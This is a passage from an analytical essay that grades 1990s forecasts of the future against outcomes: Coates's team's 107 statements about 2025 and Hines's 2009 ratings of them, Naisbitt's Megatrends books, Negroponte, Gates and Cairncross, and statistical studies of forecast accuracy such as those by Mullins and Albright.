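Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines wrote their 107 statements about 2025 for the organisations that sponsored their project, whereas Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon wrote for the general public. Coates, who ran the futures research firm Coates & Jarratt, presented the first results in a lecture in Washington. According to the minutes in the Philosophical Society of Washington's *The 2,033rd Meeting of the Society* (1994), the team drew on statistical analyses of trends and on evidence from many fields. When the French journal *Futuribles* printed the list as Coates's *L'avenir hautement probable* (1996), its editors gave a slightly different account, writing that a group of experts had compiled the statements after a critical review of forecasts made since 1970. They added that they normally avoided such lists and did not find all of this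 one convincing.

The team wrote the statements as background. Its sponsors wanted forecasts of science and technology, so it first had to decide what sort of world the technology would enter. It wrote 83 statements that it considered highly probable, in eight groups such as human health, population and worldwide tensions. It later added 24 that it thought slightly less probable, to stretch the clients' thinking. The 1997 book contains 14 scenarios based on these statements, written as a history of the years 1990 to 2025 with invented organisations and laws. The scenarios are fiction, but the statements that the team considered highly probable are forecasts.

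David Morrison, a nuclear engineer who reviewed the book for American Scientist (1998), found little documentation in it and doubted two of its forecasts for 2003: that electric cars would make up 2% of new vehicles in California, and that scientists would have fully mapped the human genome. Electric cars fell far short of 2%. The Human Genome Project announced its finished sequence in April 2003, with some stretches still missing.

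### Passing before the deadline

In 2009, with 16 years still to run, Hines gave each of the 107 statements one of four labels. These were "already happening", "coming soon", "on track" for statements he thought would come true by about 2025, and "needs a boost" for those behind schedule but still plausible. He had no label for a wrong forecast, so he gave "needs a boost" to the statement that mastodons would walk the earth again, along with at least 20 other revived species.

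Hines rated 71 statements on track (66%), 24 in need of a boost, 8 coming soon and 4 already happening. He used 66% as his accuracy figure, which oddly leaves out the 12 statements he was surest about. Including them would raise it to 78%. He noted that 66% was close to the 68% that Edward Cornish, a former editor of *The Futurist*, had found for 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue. But Cornish marked those forecasts right or wrong thirty years later, while Hines was predicting whether forecasts he had co-written would come true.

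Some of these ratings went against the evidence Hines gave for them. The team had forecast that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines conceded that "if present trends continue, this will not happen by 2025", but rated it on track because he sensed a growing public awareness of limits. He also rated factory-built housing on track, though he called it an area that is "always seemingly just around the corner". His evidence for a global currency was the euro, whose struggles he acknowledged, and the growing integration of financial markets.

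The team had expected virtual reality to be commonplace for training and recreation by 2025. Hines treated the lack of news about it as a good sign, writing that early hype had driven it out of the headlines and that development was continuing quietly. According to *Prediction vs reality*, a look back at forecasts for 2025 by the survey firm GWI, only 1 in 20 consumers worldwide owned a headset that year.

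Hines knew he might be biased, so he asked colleagues at the Association of Professional Futurists to mark the same list. More than a dozen did, and their average was 3.42 against his 4.05, where higher is better. (These averages do not fit the scale as he printed it, on which 1 means "already happening", but the comparison is still clear.) The largest gaps were on managing the world, 3.04 against 4.50, and worldwide tensions, 3.28 against 4.45. Hines thought his colleagues were perhaps too caught up in current events, and he stood by his marks. His colleagues' lower marks were more accurate. The list forecast a prominent and fairly effective supranational government, and substantially less unrest after a peak between 1995 and 2010, neither of which has happened.

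Hines graded more strictly when the forecasts were other people's and their deadline had passed. In a later blog post, he reviewed the 100 technology predictions in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* and found that 49% had clearly come true by the end of the century. He did not count another 25% that were close. The passing of the deadline probably explains much of the drop from 66% to 49%, but it may not explain all of it, because the two lists covered different things.

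### Fifteen statements after 2025

The deadline for the 1997 list has now passed as well. Fifteen of its more definite statements fared as follows.

| Statement about 2025 | Hines in 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A broadband network serves the rich world and better-off people elsewhere | Already happening | True |
| Machine translation is effective for many practical purposes | On track | True |
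| Machine learning mimics or surpasses human learning | Needs a boost | True, by a different method |
| Cars capable of 120 miles per gallon are in widespread use | On track | Arguably true, counting electric cars |
| World population is about 8.4 billion | Needs a boost | Near miss (8.2 billion) |
| Most people in rich countries live to 85 | On track | Near miss (about half) |
| An asteroid watch has made several trial deflections | On track | Partly true (one) |
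| Energy use per person in rich countries is 66% of the 1990 level | On track | False |
| Mining, logging and drilling have fallen dramatically | On track | False |
| Factory-built housing is the norm in rich countries | On track | False |
| Online voting is universal in rich countries | On track | False |
| Totally automated factories are common | Needs a boost | False |
| A global currency is in use | On track | False |
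| A nuclear release has been worse than Chernobyl | On track | False |
| The United States has universal health care | Needs a boost | False |

Hines had rated ten of these forecasts as on track. Six proved false, and only the one about translation clearly came true. Of the four he said needed a boost, one came true, one nearly did and two failed. In this small sample, the forecasts he rated as on track did no better than the ones he doubted.

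The share of true statements among the 15 definite ones is a poor guide to the whole list, because definite statements are the easiest to get wrong. The other 92 include the claims that terrorism will continue to be a problem and that English will remain the common language of business and science. Marking all 107 would give a higher hit rate.

The broadband forecast was good. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 76% of the world's people now use the internet, with rates of 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. This gap is consistent with the forecast, since the team predicted access only for rich countries and for the middle class and the prosperous elsewhere. But the team wrongly expected mobile networks to be secondary to fibre optics, and many people connect only by phone.

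ITU's figure of 6.1 billion internet users in 2025, or 74% of humanity, implies a population of about 8.2 billion, so the team's forecast of 8.4 billion was about 2% too high. The error is somewhat larger as a share of population growth, because 5.6 billion people were already alive in 1994. The team forecast an increase of 2.8 billion, and the actual increase was about 2.6 billion. The forecast was still very good, and better than Hines thought in 2009, when he marked it down after new projections pointed to 8 billion.

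Europe's total energy supply fell by 28 exajoules between 1990 and 2023, according to the United Nations' *Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2026). Its other figures imply a drop of about 22%. After allowing for a slightly larger population, supply per person fell only to about 75% of the 1990 level, even though the figures include Russia and its neighbours, whose heavy industry collapsed in the 1990s. The United States and Japan have cut less. The team also forecast that energy use per person in the rest of the world would reach 160% of the 1990 level. This was at least right in direction, and China's total supply has grown more than fivefold. Hines expected this forecast to come true simply because present trends would continue.

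The world has not stopped drilling either. Oil use grew by 1.3% in 2025 and gas by 1.6%, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy*, and BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that 86% of the world's energy still came from fossil fuels. The forecast of 120-mile-per-gallon cars did better because of electric cars. Hines thought efficient hybrids were plausible but doubted that all-electric cars were about to replace cars with engines. More than a quarter of new cars sold in 2025 were electric, Ember notes, and the most efficient models exceed 120 miles per gallon when regulators convert their electricity use into petrol. It is debatable whether such cars are "widespread", because most cars on the road still burn fuel.

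The team forecast that expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write by hand, would reach the point where machine learning would "mimic or surpass human learning". Its example, a toaster that automatically browns each kind of bread to its owner's taste, has not caught on. Hines marked the forecast down in 2009 because he judged that machines were on track to mimic human learning but not to surpass it, and he took the forecast to require both. The wording was "or", so he was stricter with himself than he needed to be. By 2025 machines had learned to match people at a wide range of tasks and to beat them at some, but through neural networks trained on data rather than expert systems.

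Three of the eight outright failures in the table are forecasts about the adoption of technology that already worked. Builders in Sweden make most detached homes in factories, but builders elsewhere still put up most houses on site. Estonia has let its citizens vote online in binding elections since 2005, so the weaker part of the voting forecast, which covered only "some jurisdictions", came true. Other rich countries have mostly avoided online voting, largely over security. Factories that run with nobody on the floor exist but are rare. Hines had noticed a similar pattern by 2009. He wrote that information technology was often moving faster than the team had forecast, while genetics was moving more slowly because applying the knowledge had proved far more complicated than the team had imagined.

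Nuclear safety went better than the team feared. The team rated Chernobyl 3 on a scale of 10 and forecast an accident or attack rated 5 or higher. The worst release since then, at Fukushima in 2011, was much smaller than Chernobyl's. The asteroid forecast, from the less probable list, was remarkably good for 1997. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit. That was one test rather than the "several" forecast, but few people in the 1990s would have expected any.

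### A magazine's verdict, and its mistake about ageing

Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025*, a short February 2025 article, judged Coates's original 83 statements after a local reporter found the press release in a desk drawer. It credited him with foreseeing the internet, virtual communities and AI, and with the phrase "computer dependent". It marked him wrong on prefabricated homes, American health care and genetically modified food, which he had expected to bring healthier french fries more than pest-resistant corn. It thought the forecast that had aged worst was that a new worldwide middle class would be a powerful force for stability and some forms of democracy.

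The magazine also marked him wrong on longevity, mistakenly saying that life expectancy in advanced nations had gone down. OECD's *Life expectancy at birth* gives an average of 81.1 years for member countries in 2023. The average fell by 0.7 years between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, and then began to recover, but 13 countries were still below their pre-pandemic level in 2023. US life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). It was below 76 when Coates wrote.

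He forecast that more people would be living to their mid-80s, which was close to certain. His less probable list included a harder version, that most people in rich countries would reach 85. Life expectancy is a mean, and early deaths pull it down, so the median newborn lives around three years longer than the mean. At the OECD average, the median is about 84, and a little under half of newborns reach 85. The health part of the forecast is weaker, since women in OECD countries spend 26% of their life after 60 in poor health, and men 24%.

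The magazine's list of complete misses is more damaging. Coates did not foresee the global rise of authoritarian government, or that the internet would make people lonelier, weaken their trust in institutions and information, and stoke unrest. The list is fair, with one exception. In statement 77, Coates predicted that the most harmful crimes in advanced nations would increasingly be computer-based, and his examples include the "introduction of maliciously false information". But he saw false information as something criminals would do to a business or a hospital, not as a problem for politics.

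### One team, one set of assumptions

The project is a useful test because the team had money, time, demanding clients and a file of earlier forecasts to learn from, and Hines later graded every statement. The team still called a global currency highly probable, so careful work does not protect forecasters from large errors. It is harder to say whether careful work helped at all, since nobody gave the same task to a less skilled group. A 1998 Gallup poll asked ordinary Americans about 2025, but mostly about different events. Open Philanthropy also complained that Kahn and Wiener's list lacked a comparison, because no one had polled experts at the time.

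The 107 forecasts are also fewer than 107 separate tests, because some rest on the same belief. Several of the failures depend on the belief that governments would hand more power to international bodies. These include the forecasts of a global currency, effective supranational government, new international law on migration and a larger UN role in making peace. Another group depends on the belief that scarcity would change how people use energy and materials. Hines acknowledged in 2009 that he held this second belief, which he had used both to write the forecasts and to grade them. He wrote that he expected growing awareness of energy and environmental problems to speed up solutions that might otherwise arrive after 2025, and that a reader who did not share this view could easily mark the list differently.

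## Megatrend books with few dates or numbers

Coates's team gave graders 107 statements about a single year. Naisbitt sold far more books but made almost no statements that specific. To check *Megatrends 2000*, a grader first has to turn each trend into a claim definite enough to be wrong, then check whether the world moved in that direction, whether it moved as far as the book predicted, and whether it did so in the decade the book named.

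### Counting newspaper space

Naisbitt found his trends through his consulting firm, the Naisbitt Group, which read several hundred local American newspapers a week and sold its conclusions to companies. The firm used content analysis, a method Marilyn Block describes in *Megatrends*, a paper on aviation with the same title as Naisbitt's 1982 book. American intelligence officers had used the method in the Second World War. Germany kept its supply figures secret, but its local newspapers reported factory closings, train arrivals and deaths, and the analysts added them up.

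Naisbitt justified using the method on a whole society by arguing that, for economic reasons, the part of a newspaper given to news (the "news hole") stays about the same size, so editors can add a new subject only by cutting an old one. He concluded that measuring which subjects gain and lose space shows how society's priorities change. Block's example is the environment, which took space from civil rights in the early 1970s and overtook it by 1973.

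The space newspapers give to news was never really fixed. American papers print more news when they sell more advertising, and in the late 1970s the New York Times added weekly sections on food, homes and science that brought in enough advertising to pay for their own pages. Even if the space were fixed, it would be a misleading guide to public interest. If a war takes a fifth of it and editors trim everything else evenly, coverage of schools shrinks by a fifth although nobody has lost interest in schools. The space also reflects what editors think will sell. A sympathetic 1983 review by the Libertarian Futurist Society describes the stories that get in as the ones people are most likely to buy a paper for.

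Block's own paper contains the best evidence against the argument. She writes that education took up about 14% of newspaper space throughout a decade in which the issues within it changed dramatically. She adds that counting stories does not suit new trends, because there are very few stories to count. The firm's analysts instead read the stories and judged which local events belonged to a national pattern. That is a sensible way to work, but it makes the closed system irrelevant, because the trends came from the analysts' judgement.

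Block says the firm has proved the method "time and time again", but her examples are past changes in coverage, not forecasts that came true. In her one forecast with a date, she predicted that within ten years machines that print airline tickets in company offices would be as common as fax machines, and travel agents would matter less. Travel agents did lose much of their business, but to websites. Airlines began issuing electronic tickets in the 1990s and eventually stopped printing paper ones.

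The book's figures were unreliable too. In a review for educators, also titled *Megatrends*, Goldman (1983) called the book "conceptually indefensible and statistically unreliable". Naisbitt had reported an estimate that a million American families were teaching their children at home in 1982. That was more than sixty times the estimate of John Holt, the home-schooling advocate whose earlier figure Naisbitt also cited, who put the number at hardly more than ten or fifteen thousand. Naisbitt was right that home schooling would grow, and it reached a million children around 2003.

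### The ten trends of *Megatrends 2000*

Naisbitt and Aburdene's sequel had spent 25 weeks on the New York Times best-seller list by July 1990, according to Levy, a technology teacher who reviewed it that year and listed its ten trends. Naisbitt and Aburdene set out to describe trends "leading to opportunities" and left crime, drugs, AIDS and deficits to others. The marks below cover the 1990s, the decade in the book's subtitle.

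| Trend | Nearest checkable claim | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global economic boom | The world economy booms through the 1990s | Partly | No | Partly |
| Renaissance in the arts | The arts replace sports as the main leisure activity | No | No | No |
| Free-market socialism | Socialist states adopt markets and stay socialist | Partly | No | Yes |
| Global lifestyles and cultural nationalism | Consumption converges while national feeling grows | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes |
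| Privatization of the welfare state | Private firms largely replace state industry and welfare services | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rise of the Pacific Rim | East Asia's economies rival Europe's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Women in leadership | Women match men as leaders in the professions | Yes | No | No |
| Age of biology | Biology replaces physics as an engine of growth | Yes | No | No |
| Religious revival | A larger share of the world's people are religious | Partly | No | No |
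| Triumph of the individual | People become more individualistic | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The decade of prosperity the book promised opened with a recession, as Paul Bennett pointed out in the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* of April 1992. World output grew slightly more slowly in the 1990s than in the 1980s, as Japan stagnated and the former Soviet economies collapsed. But the United States had its longest expansion up to that time, from 1991 to 2001, so American readers could reasonably have thought the book was right. Levy also reports a claim that the country was adding more than 2 million managerial, administrative and technical jobs a year. Over the decade, it added only about 2.2 million jobs of all kinds a year.

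The arts did not replace sports. About 41% of American adults went to a play, concert, museum or similar event in 1992 and about 39% in 2002, and the share fell further after that. Reviewers of *Megatrends 2000* disagreed about what it had claimed. Levy wrote that the arts "will" replace sports, while Kirkus Reviews wrote only that they "could" become more popular. Under Mullins's rules, only Levy's version counts as a forecast.

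The chapter on free-market socialism confused reviewers even more. In *Blissed Out on the Future*, Mead (1990) mocked the idea that socialism was turning into market socialism ("Tell that one to the Poles"), since Eastern Europe was abandoning socialism altogether. Bennett took the same chapter to mean that a market economy would replace the Eastern European system, and found this too obvious to be interesting. Both overlooked China and Vietnam, which fit the phrase best. China wrote "socialist market economy" into its constitution in 1993, and Vietnam took a similar path.

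The trend "global lifestyles and cultural nationalism" has two opposing halves, so almost any news confirms one of them. International brands spread, and Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up along national lines. The book gave no measure of either change, but Naisbitt offered some numbers in 1994 while promoting *Global Paradox*. In *Mr. Big Trend*, a *Wired* interview, Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that the world would have 1,000 countries in 50 years. Naisbitt replied that 172 countries had competed at the 1992 Olympics, that more than 200 teams were expected in 1996, and that there would probably be more than 300 in 2000. The actual numbers were 197 and 199, and the total has hardly risen since. He also expected Russia to split into as many as 40 or 50 countries. He had treated a burst of new states, most of them from two collapsing federations, as a steady trend.

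According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Megatrends 2000* predicted that private enterprise would largely replace both state-owned industry and government welfare services. Governments did sell many state companies in the 1990s, but they kept the welfare state. Public social spending in OECD countries has grown from roughly 17% of GDP in 1990 to about 21%, mostly because their populations have aged.

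The Pacific Rim forecast was the book's best. According to Publishers Weekly, the book forecast that Tokyo, Seoul, Shanghai, Taipei, Hong Kong and Singapore would rival a single-market Europe. By 2000 the combined output of the economies those cities belong to, including all of China, was not far below the European Union's, and it is now well above it. But the authors were wrong about which country would lead. Bennett records that they expected Japan to become the major economic and cultural power. Naisbitt changed his mind within a few years. His later book *Megatrends Asia*, according to Publishers Weekly, has China leading and even Japan left behind.

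Women gained ground as leaders much more slowly than the book predicted. Its 1992 sequel for women already took a critical mass of women in leadership for granted, according to Kirkus Reviews. *More Trends to Watch*, a businessman's essay from Hoover's World, treats Carly Fiorina's 1999 appointment to run Hewlett-Packard as the first milestone. In 2025, women ran about one in nine of the 500 largest American companies.

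Biology advanced quickly, but computers and networks drove the growth of the 1990s. The forecasts that Publishers Weekly lists include clones of endangered species and vaccines against killer diseases. The first such clone, a wild ox called a gaur, was born in January 2001, about a year later than forecast, and died within two days. Two malaria vaccines and the COVID-19 vaccines have since arrived.

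The religious revival that Naisbitt and Aburdene forecast happened in some places but not others. Religion returned to public life in Russia and churches grew fast in Africa, but the share of Americans with no religion rose from about 8% in 1990 to 14% in 2000 and has kept climbing. Whether their "triumph of the individual" held up depends on the period measured. *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism, Humanity's Existential Crisis*, a study of word use in books, finds American individualism at a height when measured over two centuries. Over the past 30 or 40 years, the same evidence suggests that it levelled off or peaked around the 1980s, before the forecast was made.

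Eight of the ten trends went at least partly the way the book predicted, but only the Pacific Rim forecast got the size of the change right. These ratings depend on which version of a forecast is tested. Kirkus Reviews describes the forecast about women as "a greater incidence" of female leaders in companies, and that version gets a yes in every column. The ten trends also leave out much of what mattered. Mead complained that the book described Europe without mentioning German reunification, which came eight months after he wrote.

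The book's most impressive passage may be one outside its ten trends. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet quotes Naisbitt and Aburdene on a single worldwide network that would carry voice, data, text or images to anyone, anywhere. But Elon also records that by 1995 Naisbitt was telling a Malaysian newspaper that the internet was "a great waste of time" for people who did not know what they were doing, and that business on it would take off only very slowly. He was arguably right about the speed, since online sales were still under 1% of American retail in 2000.

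### Negroponte, Gates and Cairncross

Other well-known books of the 1990s had a narrower subject, digital communication, and held up better. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, described the "Daily Me", a personal newspaper that software would assemble to suit one reader. He gave no date for it. The news site Quartz counts this as accurate, since it now describes the feeds of billions of people. But Negroponte imagined software working for the reader, while the companies that run the feeds choose items largely to keep people looking at advertisements. He also predicted that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours on the internet than watching network television. The direction was right, but he was probably some years early, since estimates put digital media ahead of all television only around 2013.

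In *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, described a pocket-sized "wallet PC" that would handle messages and schedules, store hundreds of photographs and show its owner's position by satellite. Quartz points out that this is nearly a smartphone, twelve years before the iPhone. Gates also expected viewers to choose any programme at any time instead of following a broadcast schedule. Both changes happened on a huge scale, but he expected cable and telephone companies to deliver the programmes, and an internet company, Netflix, led the way instead.

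Like Luu, Quartz credits good forecasts to knowledge of the technology, but one of its examples is evidence against this. Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had tracked a hacker through the early networks and knew them well, wrote in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that online shopping made no sense.

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, argued in *The Death of Distance* (1997) that distance would stop determining the cost of electronic communication. This came true almost completely, and an international video call now costs almost nothing. She also expected location to stop mattering for most business decisions, because companies could put any work done on a screen wherever skills were cheapest. Companies moved call centres and programming to India and the Philippines, but the best-paid screen work concentrated in a few expensive cities,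 and even the jump in remote work after 2020 has not dispersed it. She thought that freer communication would help people understand each other better and eventually promote peace. It has not yet promoted peace, and she set no date for when it would.

Of her three claims, the one about price held up best, the one about location held up less well, and the one about peace held up worst. Negroponte and Gates mostly limited their forecasts to what the devices would do and how people would use them.

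### What a vague hit is worth

Luu did not give Naisbitt a percentage. He calls the predictions in the 1982 book "horoscope-like", and the only concrete one he found was wrong, which would give a score of 0% with very wide error bars. Yet he thinks a reader who only wanted the general direction of the future would have done better with Naisbitt than with anyone else on the list, except probably Dixon. He thought the chapter on the move from an industrial to an information society was quite good and the one on "high tech/high touch" was mixed at best.

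A vague claim fits many outcomes. "High tech/high touch" is the claim that every technological force produces an opposite, anti-technological one, so it fits whether people take up a new device or resist it. In the interview with Kelly, Naisbitt's theme was that small players were gaining power, and he defended it in a way that no merger could have disproved. When Kelly asked about the enormous media mergers of the time, Naisbitt answered that they were sometimes "just dinosaurs mating" and sometimes necessary, and that where bigness survived, it would be "a different kind of bigness".

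A whole book of correct but vague claims can be little better evidence of an author's insight than one correct definite forecast. Suppose an author with real insight gets a vague claim right 95% of the time and an author without it 80% of the time. One correct claim then favours insight by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, and ten out of ten favour it by less than 6 to 1, if the claims are independent. If a definite claim comes true 40% of the time for the insightful author and 10% for the other, a single correct claim favours insight by 4 to 1. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give the same pattern.

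Luu acknowledges that it is much easier to make vague predictions sound roughly correct than to make precise ones correct. His compliment to Naisbitt still means something, because vague forecasts can be wrong, and Naisbitt's forecast about the arts failed on any reading. Alvin Toffler was nearly as vague in *Future Shock* (1970), and Luu found that he tended to name trends just as they were about to stop, such as the rising speed of travel. Naisbitt picked trends that continued, often by choosing old ones. In passages reprinted as *Excerpts from Megatrends*, he wrote that the information society had been well under way by the late 1950s, a quarter of a century before his book. Readers who had missed this learned something useful, but mostly about the present.

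### A label for whatever its user needs

Academic critics have made much the same complaint about the word "megatrend". The chapter *Megatrends* in a master's thesis on images of the future draws on the futures scholar Richard Slaughter and others to argue that the term has no theoretical basis. It says that lists of megatrends mainly describe the present, combine many smaller trends without looking closely at how they interact, and help research firms sell reports. A review of the academic literature, *Megatrends and their use in economic analyses of contemporary challenges*, calls the concept "relatively journalistic".

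The number of megatrends varies from list to list. The European Commission's *The Megatrends Hub* has 14, while Sydney Business Insights' *What are megatrends?* and the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* each have six. *Seeds of change*, a study of invasive plants, uses 15, says the boundaries between them are "rarely clear-cut", and sorts them into four "gigatrends". A guide to methods for professional futurists by Shaping Tomorrow lists "Different meanings for different organizations" as both a benefit and a disadvantage of megatrends. A bank and a hospital can each find its own plans in a term as broad as "personalization", but neither can use it to tell whether the trend failed.

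Cardiff University's *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* gives a stricter definition of a megatrend that would make the word useful. The trend must have begun in the past, be happening now, and have enough "inbuilt momentum" to be likely to continue. The paper's examples are a warming planet, an ageing British population and the growth of cities in developing countries. Ageing has momentum because everyone who will be 70 in 2050 is already alive. Individualism has no comparable momentum, yet the Sydney list includes "accelerating individualisation" alongside demographic change as if planners could rely on both equally.

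## Statistical studies of large sets of forecasts

Some researchers have assembled large sets of forecasts and scored each set by one rule. This lets them test whether some kinds of forecast are easier to get right than others, which grading one author at a time cannot do because the subject, method and grader all change from book to book. In five such studies, the overall hit rate ranges from 12% to 76%. Much of that range comes from what the researchers counted as a success, so the differences within each study are more informative than the overall rates.

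### A baseline from 1967

Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 "very likely" innovations is a useful baseline for the forecasts of the 1990s, which it predates by a generation. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each item on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). The judges differed greatly over how many of the innovations had happened, but Hines got 49% when he rated the same list alone, so the overall figure is probably about right.

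Accuracy varied much more by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. The judges gave their highest marks to cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers, and their lowest to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers and communications equipment getting steadily better and cheaper, and only had to assume the trend would continue.

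The list also allows a rare comparison of forecasters' confidence with their accuracy. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They then offered 25 less likely innovations as even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they put every item on the main list above 83%. About 45% came true, so they were badly overconfident. Calling an innovation very likely by 2000 is a forecast, even though they wrote elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

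### Mullins's 435 forecasts

Mullins has the largest sample. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, after she excluded the Brundtland Commission's *Our Common Future* because it quoted other people's forecasts instead of making its own. The team could verify 435 of the forecasts. About 35% of these succeeded under her rule, which allows an error of up to 30% of the forecast's time span.

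Thirteen of the 16 documents date from before 1990. The others are a United Nations economic outlook and a climate assessment, both from 1990, and the intelligence outlook *Global Trends 2015*. Those three supplied 54 of the verified forecasts, about one in eight. The study therefore mostly covers forecasts about the year 2000 made in the 1960s and 1970s.

Mullins compared the forecasters' methods. Quantitative trend analysis means extending a series of measurements, and qualitative trend analysis means judging where a development is heading without such a series. Two other methods had too few forecasts to support any conclusion.

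| Method | Verified forecasts | Hit rate | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer and economic models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

She then tested each method against an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. She rejected a method only if a guesser would be very unlikely to do as badly as the forecasters did. She rejected none and concluded that every method beats guessing. But this test can only show that a method is worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method is better. The experts passed even though their success rate, after she removed some outliers, was 17%, slightly below the rate for guessing.

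The relevant test is how likely a guesser would be to do as well as the forecasters did. Her figures imply a chance of less than 1% for both kinds of trend analysis, for models and for scenarios, so those four methods beat guessing, but the experts did not. An appendix gives a p-value of 0.04 for the experts, which would make them significantly worse than a guesser. This seems to be an error, because 0.04 is the result for a guesser with a 25% success rate. With a 21% rate, the p-value should be about 0.15.

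The experts' score of 16% is weak evidence about experts in general, because 60 of the 61 forecasts in that row come from one panel. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer reported that panel's forecasts in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The remaining forecast is from *Global Trends 2015*. All the qualitative trend forecasts also come from a single document, by NASA. Where several documents used the same method, their scores differed widely. Among those that extended measured series, NASA's *Outlook for Space* scored 68%, a UN study of city growth 43% and a UN outlook for agriculture 20%. The 48-point gap between the highest and lowest of these is wider than the 32-point gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

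Mullins reports that the difference between quantitative trends and expert opinion would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. Her calculation treats each forecast as an independent trial, but forecasts in one document share assumptions, as they did in Coates's list. The evidence is therefore closer to a comparison of three documents with one. Extending a measured series may well be the better method, but testing that would require different people to apply different methods to the same questions.

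### Why economic forecasts did worst

By subject, the hit rates were 41% for demographics, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, about 30% for energy and the environment, and 18% for the economy. Only the low rate for the economy is clearly more than chance variation. It comes from eight documents, so it depends less on a single author than the result about experts does. However, scenario writers made more than half of the economic forecasts, and scenarios also did fairly badly on other subjects.

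A forecast can also fail the scoring rule because of an error in the growth rate. Suppose someone in 1975 expects an economy to grow by 4% a year, which would make it 2.7 times as large by 2000, but it grows by 3%. It reaches the forecast size in 2008, eight years late, and the rule allows only seven and a half. If a demographer expects a population to grow by 2% a year over the same period and it grows by 1.8%, the forecast is less than three years out and passes. Economic growth quite often differs from its expected rate by a full point over 25 years, but population growth rarely does, because most of the people who will have children in that time are already alive.

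Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, but he was disappointed with the result. His main objection is that Mullins read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 a forecaster expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had first reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed window. In 1975 NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The antennas were already in place in 1972, so Mullins scored the forecast as 13 years off.

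Some forecasts do not predict when an event will happen, such as a statement that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Mullins writes that her data contain no negative forecasts, but Muehlhauser found this one among them. He also doubts that the random guess is a sensible comparison, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. His caution seems right for the comparison of methods, but the result for economic forecasts is more reliable because misreadings like that of the fusion forecast affected population forecasts too.

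### Does accuracy fall with distance?

An earlier study by the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes of about 300 technology forecasts that the group had analysed for the Pentagon. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. Mullins, one of the co-authors, found no such drop in 2018. The success rates were 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones.

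The two samples overlap very little in how far ahead their forecasts look. Mullins included no forecasts shorter than ten years, so she could not have seen a drop in accuracy between short and long forecasts. Forecasts of more than 20 years make up 60% of her sample, but Fye and colleagues removed them as outliers. Many of her longest forecasts are also about population, which changes slowly.

This explains only part of the gap, because her technology forecasts, which all looked ten or more years ahead, succeeded 37% of the time, well above 14%. NASA probably accounts for much of the rest. Its two documents supplied 65 forecasts, of which 52% succeeded. If all 65 were about technology, which seems likely, the other technology forecasts in the sample succeeded only 21% of the time. When NASA forecasts space technology, it is partly describing its own plans, which it has some power to carry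 out.

The 30% rule can also hide a decline in accuracy, because it gives longer forecasts a wider window. Mullins calculated that an uninformed guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years, 27% at 25 years and 32% at 30 years. A hit rate of 34% at ten years is nearly three times the rate for guessing, while 36% at 25 or 30 years is only slightly better. So her flat hit rates are compatible with forecasters knowing much less about the distant future than about the near one. This comparison relies on the guessing baseline that Muehlhauser distrusts, but the window widens with the length of the forecast whatever the baseline.

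*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that forecast accuracy does not decline at a single rate. It analysed judgments that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. Both groups answered the same questions and gave probabilities, which avoids the main weakness of the Mullins data. The topics are narrow and were chosen because they change slowly, so the results may not apply to technology.

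### Weapons for 2020

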